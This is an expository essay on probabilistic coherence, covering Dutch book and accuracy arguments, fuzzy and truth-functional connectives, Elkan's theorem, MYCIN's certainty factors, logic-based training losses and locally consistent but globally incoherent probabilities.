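# Continuous relaxations of true-or-false beliefs and the incoherent probabilities they produce

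## Degrees of belief and when a set of them is impossible

A proposition is a claim that is either true or false, such as that it will rain in Boston tomorrow, that a pipe has burst, or that some large number is prime. People often have to act before they know which it is, so they express their confidence in the claim as a number between 0 and 1. Philosophers call this number a degree of belief or a credence, and forecasters call it a probability. Early expert systems assigned such numbers to medical and geological conclusions, and neural networks and language models now assign them to almost any kind of claim.

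In mathematics, a continuous relaxation lets values that must be 0 or 1 take any value from 0 to 1. For a single claim that could be true or false, every number in that range is a possible degree of belief. With several claims, logic can rule out some combinations. For example, no evidence could justify being 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it will stay dry, although either number is possible on its own. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 worked out when a set of degrees of belief is coherent, and researchers who test the probabilities of people or programs still rely on their answer.

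### Worlds and their weighted averages

A world is one logically possible assignment of true or false to all the propositions under discussion. *Probabilistic Logic* (Nilsson, 1986) uses an example with three propositions: P, "if P then Q", and Q. "If P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Three propositions allow eight combinations of true and false, but four of them are contradictory. For instance, P and "if P then Q" can't both be true while Q is false. With 1 for true and 0 for false, and the propositions in the order listed, the four remaining worlds are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0).

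Someone who doesn't know which of these worlds is actual can spread a total weight of 1 over them. The probability of a proposition is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. If the four worlds have weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, in that order, then P has probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, "if P then Q" has 0.8, and Q has 0.7. The triple (0.7, 0.8, 0.7) is the weighted average of the four worlds, taken coordinate by coordinate.

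A set of probabilities is coherent if some probability distribution over worlds could produce it, and incoherent otherwise. De Finetti showed that the coherent sets are exactly the weighted averages of worlds. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives a proof that is mostly routine. If a distribution over worlds produces the numbers, the probabilities of the worlds serve as the weights. Conversely, if the numbers are a weighted average of worlds, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a distribution over worlds that produces the numbers.

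Each world is a corner of a cube with one dimension per proposition, and the coherent points fill the solid that has those worlds as its corners (the convex hull). For the two propositions A and not-A, the cube is a square. Only two of its corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are worlds, so the coherent points are the line segment between them, where the two numbers add up to 1. The pair (0.6, 0.6) is incoherent because it lies off this segment.

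The same reasoning gives the limits on a conjunction. Suppose P(A) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.6, and let x be the probability of "A and B". There are four possible worlds: both true, only A true, only B true, and neither true. Their weights must add up to 1, so they are x, 0.7 − x, 0.6 − x and x − 0.3. No weight can be negative, so x lies between 0.3 and 0.6. B is never true without A when x is 0.6, and at least one of the two is always true when x is 0.3. In general, the probability of the conjunction is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B). The product, 0.42, is allowed here, but it is correct only if A and B are independent.

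Nilsson drew the same lesson for inference. In ordinary logic, P and "if P then Q" together imply Q, but their probabilities only bound the probability of Q. It must be at least P(P) + P(if P then Q) − 1 and at most P(if P then Q). If P has probability 0.7 and the conditional has 0.8, Q can have any probability from 0.5 to 0.8. The probabilities of P and the conditional must also add up to at least 1, because at least one of the two is true in each of the four worlds. Giving 0.4 to P and 0.5 to "if P then Q" is therefore incoherent, whatever probability Q gets.

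The account so far assumes that each proposition is either true or false. *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (2012) drops this assumption and finds that rational degrees of belief are still weighted averages of the possible truth-value assignments, but the list of assignments is different. Suppose a claim can be neither true nor false, and the ideal credence in such a claim is 0. Then A and not-A have a third possible assignment, (0, 0), which makes the pair (0.6, 0.2) acceptable, while (0.6, 0.6) remains impossible. Coherence depends on which assignments are possible, so two people who disagree about whether some credences are coherent may in fact disagree about the logic of the claims.

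### How a set of numbers can miss

The most obvious failure is a number below 0 or above 1, since an average of zeros and ones always lies between 0 and 1. This can happen when someone combines valid probabilities with a wrong formula. For example, adding 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B to get the probability of "A or B" gives 1.3.

More often each number is in range but two or three of them together break a rule. Some rules are identities, such as that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, or that the probability that one of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models about the next day's return on a stock, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. In one especially bad draw the answers were 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833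 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833. Other rules are orderings, such as that a claim can't be more probable than another claim it entails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of someone who is more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five.

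A set of probabilities can also pass every check on pairs and other small groups even though no single distribution over worlds produces all of them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, therefore favors testing the whole set at once, because that test covers everything the probability axioms imply about those probabilities.

### The Dutch book argument

So far incoherence is only a mismatch between some numbers and a geometric region. Why should anyone mind it? The older answer uses money.

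Suppose a forecaster assigns probability 0.6 to A and 0.6 to not-A, and will buy bets at those prices. The forecaster will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if A is true, and another 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if A is false. A bettor who sells the forecaster both tickets collects 1.20. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor pays out 1 and keeps 0.20 whether or not A is true. A set of bets that guarantees someone a loss at their own stated probabilities is called a Dutch book.

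If the two numbers add up to less than 1, the bettor buys both tickets. At 0.6 and 0.2, they cost 0.80 together and are certain to pay 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to exploit a violation of each axiom of probability. If the forecaster prices a ticket at 1.10, the bettor sells it, because it never pays more than 1. If the price is negative, the forecaster pays the bettor to take a ticket that may also win. The bettor can also profit when the forecaster gives a statement a higher probability than another statement it implies. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.5 to "Eliot wrote more than six novels" and 0.4 to "more than five". The bettor sells the first ticket and buys the second, gaining 0.10 immediately, and if the first ticket pays out, so does the second.

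De Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is open to a Dutch book if and only if it is incoherent. Both directions follow from the geometry.

- If the stated probabilities are a weighted average of worlds, take any set of bets and average the bettor's gain over the worlds with those same weights. The average is exactly zero. Numbers that average zero can't all be positive, so no sure gain exists.
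- If the stated probabilities lie outside the region of weighted averages, a flat surface separates them from every world. The coefficients of that surface are the stakes the bettor needs. In the example, the line on which the two numbers add up to 1.1 has (0.6, 0.6) on one side and both worlds on the other, and its coefficients are 1 and 1, so the bettor sells one ticket of each.

The arbitrage profit, the largest gain a bettor can guarantee for a fixed total stake, measures how incoherent the degrees of belief are.

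The "only if" half matters because without it, coherence might still leave people who satisfied it exposed, and there would be no particular reason to prefer it to other requirements.

### Whether a price expresses a belief

The mathematics of the Dutch book is sound, but the inference from prices to beliefs is much weaker. A person may be 60% confident of something but decline to bet on it, and so lose nothing. A person might also find each of two bets acceptable but not both together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveler who has four dollars and needs two for the bus. The traveler could accept one two-dollar bet but not two, because losing both would leave no bus fare. An eccentric bookmaker could also take the other side of every trade and give the incoherent person a sure gain. With language models, the bets are fictional. Andrews and Sarkar treat their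 "profits" as a measure, not as money, and add that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to anything it believes.

Mathematical claims clearly show the gap between bets and beliefs. Someone who has no idea whether a formula is a theorem might sensibly give it a probability of 0.5. But if the formula is a theorem, it is true in every world, and if its negation is a theorem, it is false in every world. In either case, 0.5 is open to a Dutch book. The only safe probability is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and neither reflects the person's evidence.

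The objection underlying these cases, which Joyce (1998) quotes from Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, is that a guaranteed loss of money "just isn't epistemologically relevant to the truth of those beliefs". Defenders reply that the bets only illustrate a deeper fault, which is that the incoherent person values the same prospect differently depending on how someone describes it. Joyce accepts that reading but thinks it falls short because it reveals a fault in preferences. An argument about belief ought to show that incoherent beliefs do worse as beliefs.

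### The accuracy argument

Joyce's own argument measures how accurate the beliefs are, without involving a bettor. A degree of belief in a truth is more accurate the closer it is to 1, and a degree of belief in a falsehood is more accurate the closer it is to 0. The usual measure is squared error, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded as 0 or 1 is now called the Brier score, and lower scores are better.

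The forecaster who gives 0.6 to both A and not-A has squared errors of 0.16 and 0.36 if A is true, for a total of 0.52. If A is false, the two errors swap and the total is the same. The coherent pair (0.5, 0.5) has a total of 0.50 in either case, so the forecaster could have guaranteed a smaller total error without learning anything about A.

The reason is Pythagoras's theorem. Summed squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the actual world. The perpendicular from (0.6, 0.6) to the segment of coherent pairs lands on (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.02. The original forecast, the landing point and either world form a right triangle, so the original error of 0.52 equals the landing point's error of 0.50 plus 0.02. Joyce gives a lopsided example, (0.6, 0.2), for which the perpendicular lands on (0.7, 0.3). The total error falls from 0.20 to 0.18 if the claim is true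 and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it is false. With more propositions, the triangle may be obtuse at the landing point, in which case the error falls by more than the squared distance moved.

De Finetti already had the result for squared error. Joyce wanted one that didn't depend on the choice of yardstick, and proved that incoherent beliefs lose out under any measure of inaccuracy that meets six conditions. Maher, in *Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism*, objected that two of the six are implausible and that the proof fails without them. The version philosophers mostly rely on now comes from Predd and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2009, and it replaces Joyce's list with one main requirement. A scoring rule is proper if a person who wants the best expected score does best by stating their real probability, and does strictly worse by stating any other. Squared error qualifies. Someone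 whose real probability is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 0.6 and 0.2425 for saying 0.65. The theorem, for any continuous proper scoring rule summed over finitely many propositions, has two parts:

- For every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with a lower penalty in every world.
- For a coherent forecast, no other forecast has a penalty at least as low in every world.

Predd and colleagues illustrate incoherence with two events, E and F, where E can't happen unless F does. One forecaster gives E a probability of 0.6 and F 0.9. Another gives E 0.95 and F 0.55, which is incoherent because E can't be more probable than F.

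| World | Penalty for (0.6, 0.9) | Penalty for (0.95, 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| E and F both true | 0.17 | 0.205 |
| Only F true | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| Both false | 1.17 | 1.205 |

The argument against (0.6, 0.6) relies on the scoring rule being proper. Absolute error is improper because someone whose real probability is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.47 for reporting 0.65. The argument fails under absolute error. For any pair of numbers on A and not-A, the penalty if A is true and the penalty if A is false add up to exactly 2, so a pair with a lower penalty than another in one case has a higher penalty in the other. The argument holds under the logarithmic score, which is proper, since the penalty is 1.43 for (0.6, 0.6) and 1.39 for (0.5, 0.5) whether or not A is true.

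The main question, then, is why a measure of accuracy should be proper. Joyce's 2009 answer is that under an improper measure, some coherent person would regard a different set of beliefs as at least as good as their own, and could switch to it without new evidence. That seems a fair reason to distrust such measures, though philosophers still dispute it. The theorem's other restrictions matter less. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (2021) extends the theorem to rules that don't add up scores claim by claim, and *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) considers infinitely many claims.

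Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raise a more practical objection, which concerns evidence. A person knows that a trick coin lands heads with probability 0.7 and gives heads 0.7, but gives tails 0.6. The natural correction is to keep 0.7 and lower tails to 0.3. This reduces total squared error from 0.45 to 0.18 if the coin lands heads, but raises it from 0.65 to 0.98 if it lands tails. Every forecast that does better in both cases moves heads away from 0.7, the number that was right. Some philosophers conclude that a person can rationally stay incoherent in such a case. It seems safer to conclude only that the theorem guarantees a better set of numbers exists without identifying which of the original numbers was wrong.

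The argument also assumes that the forecast does not influence the outcome. If someone reads the forecaster's mind and makes A true or false in response, an incoherent pair can be the most accurate one available.

### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Coherence, calibration and accuracy are different properties that people confuse when they call probabilities good. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often such claims turn out to be true, so about 70% of the claims given a probability of 0.7 should be true. They are accurate if they are close to the truth on each claim, as measured by the Brier score. A set of probabilities can have any one of these properties without the other two.

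Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who gives probability 1 to one exact outcome, such as every stock rising by precisely 150%, is coherent on any set of questions. Similarly, a forecaster who gives rain probability 1 and no rain probability 0 on each of ten days is coherent, because it could rain on all ten. If it rains on only two, the claims given probability 1 come true 20% of the time, and the Brier score is 0.8, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 to everything.

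A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still give incoherent probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and a forecaster gives each a 0.5 chance. The forecaster also gives 0.5 to an unrelated fourth claim, which turns out to be true. Two of the four claims are true, so the claims given 0.5 came true half the time and calibration is perfect. But the three candidates' chances add up to 1.5 instead of 1, and the Brier score is 0.25, which is what someone who knew nothing would get by giving every claim 0.5.

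A forecaster can also be accurate without being coherent or calibrated. Suppose a forecaster answers ten yes-or-no questions, each time giving 0.9 to the correct answer and 0.2 to the wrong one. Each pair adds up to 1.1, so the probabilities are incoherent. They are also miscalibrated, since the claims at 0.9 were always true and the claims at 0.2 never were. But the Brier score is 0.025, which is excellent. The coherent pair (0.85, 0.15) would have scored 0.0225, and it would also have scored better than the original pair if the other answer had been correct each time. Incoherence therefore worsened this forecaster's score by only 0.0025, far less than plain error worsened the ten-day rain forecaster's.

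Calibration can even conflict with accuracy. Joyce describes someone who has strong evidence for two of four claims and gives those two 0.9 and the other two 0.5. This person then learns that exactly two of the four are true. The sensible response is to lower the second pair toward 0, but discarding the evidence and giving all four 0.5 would guarantee perfect calibration.

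## Computing "and", "or" and "not" on values between 0 and 1

Assigning a weight to every possible world gives coherent probabilities, but the number of worlds can double with each new proposition, so twenty propositions can have more than a million. In ordinary logic, a truth table gives the value of "A and B" from the values of A and B, so a long formula can be evaluated from its smallest parts up, without listing every world. A rule is truth-functional if it computes the value of a compound claim from the values of its parts alone. Fuzzy logic, early medical expert systems and several methods of training neural networks extended truth tables to the numbers between 0 and 1 so that formulas could still be evaluated this way.

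### Three rules and their errors

Nearly all of these systems compute "not A" as 1 − a, where a is the value of A. For "and", they mostly use one of three rules. Each rule has a matching "or", because "A or B" is false exactly when A and B are both false.

| Rule | "A and B" | "A or B" | "A and not A" at a = 0.5 | "A and A" at a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | the smaller of a and b | the larger of a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
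| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | a + b, or 1 if that is more than 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct probability | depends on how A and B are related | depends on how A and B are related | 0 | 0.5 |

The minimum rule correctly gives "A and A" the same value as A, but it can give the contradiction "A and not A" a value as high as 0.5. The Łukasiewicz rule correctly gives the contradiction a value of 0 but gets "A and A" wrong, and the product rule gets both wrong. All three match the ordinary truth table when the inputs are 0 or 1, so the errors appear only for inputs between 0 and 1.

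These errors can grow when a claim is repeated. Under the product rule, if A has value 0.6, the equivalent claim "A or A" has value 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84. A third copy raises the value to 0.936, and enough copies would bring it arbitrarily close to 1 without any new evidence about A.

### Why no formula can work

Let A be the claim that a fair coin will land heads, and let B be either the same claim or the claim that the coin will land tails. B has probability 0.5 in both cases, but "A and B" has probability 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. A truth-functional rule has the same two inputs each time, so it gives the same output, which must be wrong in at least one case. The same problem arises with other probabilities. If A has probability 0.3 and B has 0.7, "A and B" has probability 0 when B is the negation of A, but 0.3 when A entails B.

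Each of the three rules for "and" gives the correct probability under a different assumption about how the two claims are related, which their individual probabilities don't determine. The product is correct if the claims are independent. The minimum is the upper limit on a conjunction from the previous section, and it is correct if one claim entails the other. The Łukasiewicz value is the lower limit, and it is correct if the claims overlap as little as their probabilities allow.

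Suppose someone still wants a single rule f that gets repetition and contradiction right, so that f(x, x) = x and f(x, 1 − x) = 0. Suppose also that f is monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output. Then x can only be 0 or 1:

- If x is at most 0.5, then 1 − x is at least x, so f(x, 1 − x) is at least f(x, x). The first of these is 0 and the second is x, so x must be 0.
- If x is more than 0.5, then x is greater than 1 − x, so f(x, 1 − x) is at least f(1 − x, 1 − x). That makes 0 at least 1 − x, so x must be 1.

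The only values on which such a rule works are the ones that ordinary logic already covers.

### Elkan's theorem and the replies to it

Fuzzy logic, which grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's work in 1965, gives "A and B" the smaller of the two values, "A or B" the larger, and "not A" 1 minus the value of A. In *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, Elkan (1994) added the requirement that logically equivalent statements get the same value. Elkan compared two ways of writing "if A then B": "not (A and not B)" and "B, or neither A nor B". If A has value 0.2 and B has 0.4, the first comes to 0.8 and the second to 0.6. Elkan proved that if such pairs must always agree, the value of any B equals either the value of A or 1 minus that value, so the whole system can have only two values. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade had published a related result years earlier, as Elkan acknowledged. They showed that if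 truth-functional values respect all of classical logic and the connectives are continuous, every value is 0 or 1.

Yet products that used fuzzy logic, such as camcorders and car transmissions, were selling well at the time. Elkan explained that these were controllers, which typically had fewer than 100 rules, did not feed one rule's conclusion into another, and used numbers that engineers had tuned until the device behaved well, so errors in combining values had little chance to build up. In databases covering more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988, Elkan found no report of a deployed expert system that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. Zadeh replied with several examples, including the medical system Cadiag-2, but Elkan answered that the papers on that system described only clinical trials.

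The most useful replies concerned what the numbers mean. Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel imagined that John Doe's plane had crashed somewhere remote. With no news of survivors, someone might give 0.5 to "John Doe is alive", and fuzzy logic then gives 0.5 to "John Doe is dead" and 0.5 to "John Doe is both dead and alive". Dubois, Prade and Philippe Smets defended fuzzy logic but would not have used it here, because they distinguished a degree of truth from a degree of belief. A man known to be 1.75 meters tall may be tall to degree 0.5 and not tall to degree 0.5, and a value of 0.5 for "tall and not tall" describes this borderline case reasonably well. John Doe is either alive or dead, so the 0.5 in his case measures someone's ignorance.

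Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, argued that degrees of truth may be truth-functional but that degrees of belief in ordinary true-or-false claims cannot be. Elkan and these critics agreed about such beliefs but disagreed about whether Elkan's fourth requirement was relevant to fuzzy logic. The critics said no serious author in the field had ever adopted it. Trillas and Alsina (2001), in *Elkanʹs theoretical argument, reconsidered*, found that fuzzy systems can satisfy Elkan's equivalence if they give up the usual duality between "and" and "or".

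Some measures of belief are truth-functional for one connective, as probability is for "not". Possibility theory, which Zadeh proposed in the 1970s, gives each world a degree of possibility, and gives each claim the highest degree among the worlds where it is true. The possibility of "A or B" is therefore the larger of the two possibilities, but the possibility of "A and B" can be anything up to the smaller. For example, with no news from the crash, "alive" and "dead" each have possibility 1, while "alive and dead" has possibility 0.

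Elkan doubted that the line between truth and belief was sharp, since the degree to which 1.80 meters counts as tall might be the probability that people would call someone of that height tall. Dubois and Prade had suggested something similar in the 1980s. Their paper *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* treated "young" as an age range with uncertain limits, and took the degree to which Mary is young to be the probability that the range includes her age. Wherever the limits lie, Mary is either inside the range or outside it, so "young and not young" has probability 0 and the minimum rule fails again. A defender of the rule needs degrees of truth that are not probabilities of this kind.

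A related mistake is to treat "unknown" as a truth value halfway between true and false, as people often do with Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic. Dubois and Prade (2018) note in *A Crash Course on Generalized Possibilistic Logic* that "p and not p" then gets the value 1/2, even though it is known to be false. Dubois (2011) explains in *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States* that someone who doesn't know whether p is true still has only two truth values to consider, 0 and 1. The remedy is to evaluate the whole formula once with p true and once with p false, which amounts to going back to possible worlds. "P and not p" is then false both times, and "p or not p" is true both times.

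### MYCIN's certainty factors

The best-known attempt to compute with uncertain rules is the system of certainty factors that Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed in the mid-1970s for MYCIN, an expert system that diagnosed meningitis and blood infections and recommended treatment. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts that they began with Bayes' theorem but gradually stopped interpreting their numbers purely as probabilities. Bayesian diagnosis programs of the time usually assumed that a patient had exactly one of the listed diseases, and that symptoms were independent once the disease was known. Many researchers considered those assumptions unrealistic, and certainty factors were supposed to avoid them.

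A certainty factor is a number from −1 to 1 that an expert attaches to a rule of the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis". It measures how much the evidence changes belief in the hypothesis. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016; written in the early 1990s) illustrates the arithmetic with Sherlock Holmes. Watson, who likes practical jokes, and the more reliable Mrs. Gibbons both phone Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Their calls support "alarm" with factors of 0.5 and 0.9, which combine to 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The rule from "alarm" to "burglary" has a factor of 0.99, so the calls support "burglary" with a factor of 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94. When a rule requires several pieces of evidence together, MYCIN takes the smallest of their factors, and when any one of them is enough, it takes the largest.

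The formula for combining the two calls is the product rule for "or", so it has the same problem with repetition. Heckerman's example is radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands had died at Chernobyl. If each report has a factor of 0.6, two of them give 0.84 and three give 0.936. The formula gives the same numbers even if all three reporters relied on a single phone interview.

Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that much of MYCIN's certainty factor scheme was ordinary probability theory with hidden assumptions of independence. For favorable evidence, the original definition made the factor the share of remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Evidence that raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the doubt, so its factor is 0.5. Evidence that raises the probability of another from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the doubt from 0.8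 to 0.2, so its factor is 0.75. MYCIN ranked hypotheses by their certainty factors, so it would rank the second disease first, although its probability is 0.8 and the first disease's is 0.9.

Adams also found that experts could not choose the factors freely without contradicting probability theory. Suppose one patient in eleven has a disease, and a finding with a factor of 0.7 raises its probability to 8/11. If a second finding is independent of the first, both among patients in general and among those with the disease, it can multiply that probability by at most 11/8, since the result can't exceed 1. Its factor must therefore be below 0.04, but MYCIN let an expert give it 0.7 as well. The minimum rule for combined hypotheses had a more familiar fault, which was that it could support two diseases together even if they excluded each other.

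Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN’s Certainty Factors* (1985) confirmed that the original definition contradicted MYCIN's own combining rules, and proposed changing it to fit them. The new definition uses the likelihood ratio λ, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For favorable evidence, the factor is (λ − 1)/λ, so Watson's 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 2 and Mrs. Gibbons's 0.9 to a ratio of 10. Under Bayes' theorem, the ratios of independent evidence are multiplied, so the combined ratio is 20 and the combined factor is 0.95, the same value MYCIN computes.

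This works only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. With more than two hypotheses, the second condition almost never holds. Heckerman gives the example of identifying an aircraft from clues such as its speed and size. The clues might be independent for any one type of plane, but "not this type" covers a mixture of airliners and fighters, in which speed and size are related. Certainty factors therefore relied on stronger assumptions than the Bayesian programs they were meant to improve on.

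Another failure came from chaining rules. Suppose earthquakes can also set off Holmes's alarm, and the radio reports one. The report raises belief in an earthquake and therefore in the alarm, and the rule from "alarm" to "burglary" then raises belief in a burglary. The report should instead make a burglary less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Adding a rule that counts an earthquake as evidence against burglary doesn't solve the problem, since it would also apply if nobody had phoned about an alarm. Fully fixing the problem within the system requires a separate rule for every combination of observations, which is the long table the shortcut was supposed to avoid. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, recommended belief networks instead. These store only the direct dependencies between propositions, which together define one distribution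 over worlds.

Even so, MYCIN performed well. Adams thought this was because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. B. Chandrasekaran, in a reply printed with Elkan's article, describes how Gregory Cooper and William Clancey made MYCIN's certainty factors much coarser and found that it solved the same cases as well as before. The medical rules supported the right answers so strongly that the exact numbers hardly mattered. The experiment is good evidence that an incoherent system can choose well among diagnoses, but it gives no reason to read a certainty factor of 0.94 as a probability.

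### Logic as a training loss

Developers also use truth-functional rules to train neural networks. Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss, using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each output changes. A developer may want the network to obey a rule, such as that every cat is an animal. An ordinary truth value gives no gradient because it jumps between 0 and 1, but a fuzzy value changes smoothly almost everywhere. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) uses fuzzy connectives to compute the degree to which a network's outputs satisfy a set of rules, and trains the network to increase it.

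A rule that makes sense in logic can be hard to train with. One example is "A and B" when A has value 0.3 and B has value 0.4.

- The minimum is 0.3, and only A affects it. Training would raise A and ignore B.
- The Łukasiewicz value is 0, and small changes to either input leave it at 0. Training gets no signal at all.
- The product is 0.12, and both inputs affect it. The signal fades if both values are close to 0.

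*sLTN* (2026) calls the first of these problems a single-passing gradient and the fading signal a vanishing gradient. A third problem, the exploding gradient, arises near the ends of the range. For instance, the logarithm of an output has a slope of 1,000 when the output is 0.001, which can make training unstable. Longer rules make the Łukasiewicz problem worse. According to *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), a rule with n conditions produces a signal only when their values add up to more than n − 1, so ten conditions must average more than 0.9.

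The minimum also does badly on general rules. If a rule applies to thousands of examples, its value is that of the worst example, so a single exception can dominate training. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) lists this as a drawback, and finds that the logarithm of the product corresponds to cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. *logLTN* (2023) likewise reports that earlier work found the product rules most suitable, and looks for a version that does all the arithmetic in logarithms. Developers thus favor the product, although it gives the wrong values for both "A and A" and "A and not A".

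Logically equivalent formulas can train a network differently. "If A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B" and to "not A, or both A and B". When A and B are both 0.5, the product rules give the first version a value of 0.75 and the second 0.625. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the value, it is 0.29 for the first and 0.47 for the second. As B rises from 0.5, the loss initially falls at a rate of 0.67 for the first version but only 0.40 for the second. A developer who rewrites a rule without changing its logical meaning may therefore change how strongly training pushes the network to satisfy it.

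"A or not A" is true in every world, so training a network on it should have no effect. But the product rules give it a value of 0.75 when A is at 0.5, 0.84 when A is at 0.8, and 1 only when A is at 0 or 1, so training on it would make the network more certain about A without any evidence. The minimum and maximum rules have the same effect. The Łukasiewicz "or" avoids this by giving the formula a value of 1 whatever the value of A. Few people would add such a rule on purpose, but one could easily be part of a longer formula.

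These distortions may still be harmless. All the fuzzy rules agree with ordinary logic at 0 and 1, so a network whose outputs are all exactly 0 or 1 and satisfy every formula has zero loss under any of them. If labeled examples push the outputs close to 0 or 1, the choice of rule mainly affects how quickly training reaches those values. The risk is greatest where the examples don't determine the answer, because the output may then depend on the shape of the loss.

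### Semantic loss and the independence dispute

Semantic loss avoids the problem of equivalent formulas by going back to worlds. Suppose a network gives claim i the probability pᵢ. The probability of a world is the product, over all the claims, of pᵢ if the claim is true in that world and 1 − pᵢ if it is false. Semantic loss adds up these probabilities for the worlds that satisfy the rule and takes the negative logarithm:

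semantic loss = −log Σ (over worlds that satisfy the rule) Π (over claims i) [pᵢ if i is true in the world, 1 − pᵢ if it is false]

"If A then B" is true in three of the four worlds. With both claims at 0.5, each world has probability 0.25, so the probabilities of those three worlds sum to 0.75 and the loss is 0.29, however the developer writes the rule. "A or not A" is true in every world, so the sum is 1 and the loss is always 0.

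The sum can take a lot of computation because a rule about n claims may have up to 2ⁿ satisfying worlds. Some rules are easy, such as "exactly one of these n labels is correct", which has only n. In general, computing the sum is a problem known as weighted model counting, and nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Developers often compile the rule once into a circuit that shares repeated parts of the calculation. Each training step then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, which is exponentially large for some rules.

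The formula multiplies the probabilities of separate claims, so it treats them as independent given the network's input. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that losses that assume this independence bias networks toward overconfidence and are hard to minimize, because they are non-convex and their lowest points are usually disconnected.

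For example, suppose the rule is "exactly one of A and B is true" and an image fits both equally well. A sensible belief would give probability 0.5 to "only A" and 0.5 to "only B", which satisfies the rule with certainty. But if the network gives A and B independent probabilities of 0.5, "both" and "neither" each have probability 0.25, so the rule holds with probability only 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss reaches 0 only when the network is certain that one is true and the other is false. Training therefore favors choosing one, even though the image gives no reason to.

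*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) replies that the independence assumption helps learning. It treats semantic loss as a special case of training in which the network learns only that one of several answers is correct. Without independence, such training can have a winner-take-all effect, in which the answer that starts slightly ahead gains most from each update and crowds out the rest. Independence avoided this effect in the paper's experiments. The paper also attributes van Krieken and colleagues' conclusions to a nonstandard semantic loss that omits negative examples, so it says they do not carry over directly to standard practice. It accepts that networks can learn reasoning shortcuts, which satisfy the rules with the wrong labels.

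The reply is a good reason not to attribute poor learning in general to independence. But whatever the loss or training examples, two independent outputs can't divide belief evenly between "only A" and "only B" without also giving weight to "both" and "neither", which the "exactly one" rule forbids. A network with such outputs may classify most images correctly and still be unable to represent uncertainty about which of two labels applies while ruling out both and neither.

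## Locally consistent numbers that no joint distribution can produce

Many programs avoid summing over every possible world by keeping a probability for each claim and each small group of claims, and requiring a shared claim to have the same probability in every group that contains it. These numbers satisfy every rule that applies to one group at a time, but there may be no joint distribution over all the claims that produces them. This can happen with only three claims.

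### Three people and two rooms

Ann, Ben and Cara are each in the kitchen or the garden. A forecaster gives each of them a probability of 0.5 of being in the kitchen, and is certain that any two of them are in different rooms. Each pair has a joint distribution that fits these beliefs. For Ann and Ben, it gives 0.5 to "Ann in the kitchen, Ben in the garden" and 0.5 to the reverse. The three pair distributions also agree on each person's probability of being in the kitchen. But at least two of the three people must be in the same room, so no joint distribution over all three can match every pair.

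In two of the eight worlds, everyone is in the same room, so no pair is apart. In each of the other six, two people are together and one is alone, so exactly two pairs are apart. The average number of separated pairs is therefore at most 2 under any distribution over worlds. That average must equal the sum of the three pairs' probabilities of being apart, but the forecaster's probabilities sum to 3. A bettor who sells the forecaster a ticket on each pair for 1 collects 3 and pays out at most 2. The bettor must sell all three tickets to guarantee a profit, because any two pairs can be apart at once.

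Even moderate probabilities can be incoherent. If the three pairs have the same probability of being apart, that probability can be at most 2/3, so 0.7 for each is incoherent. A test on a single pair would allow any value from 0 to 1.

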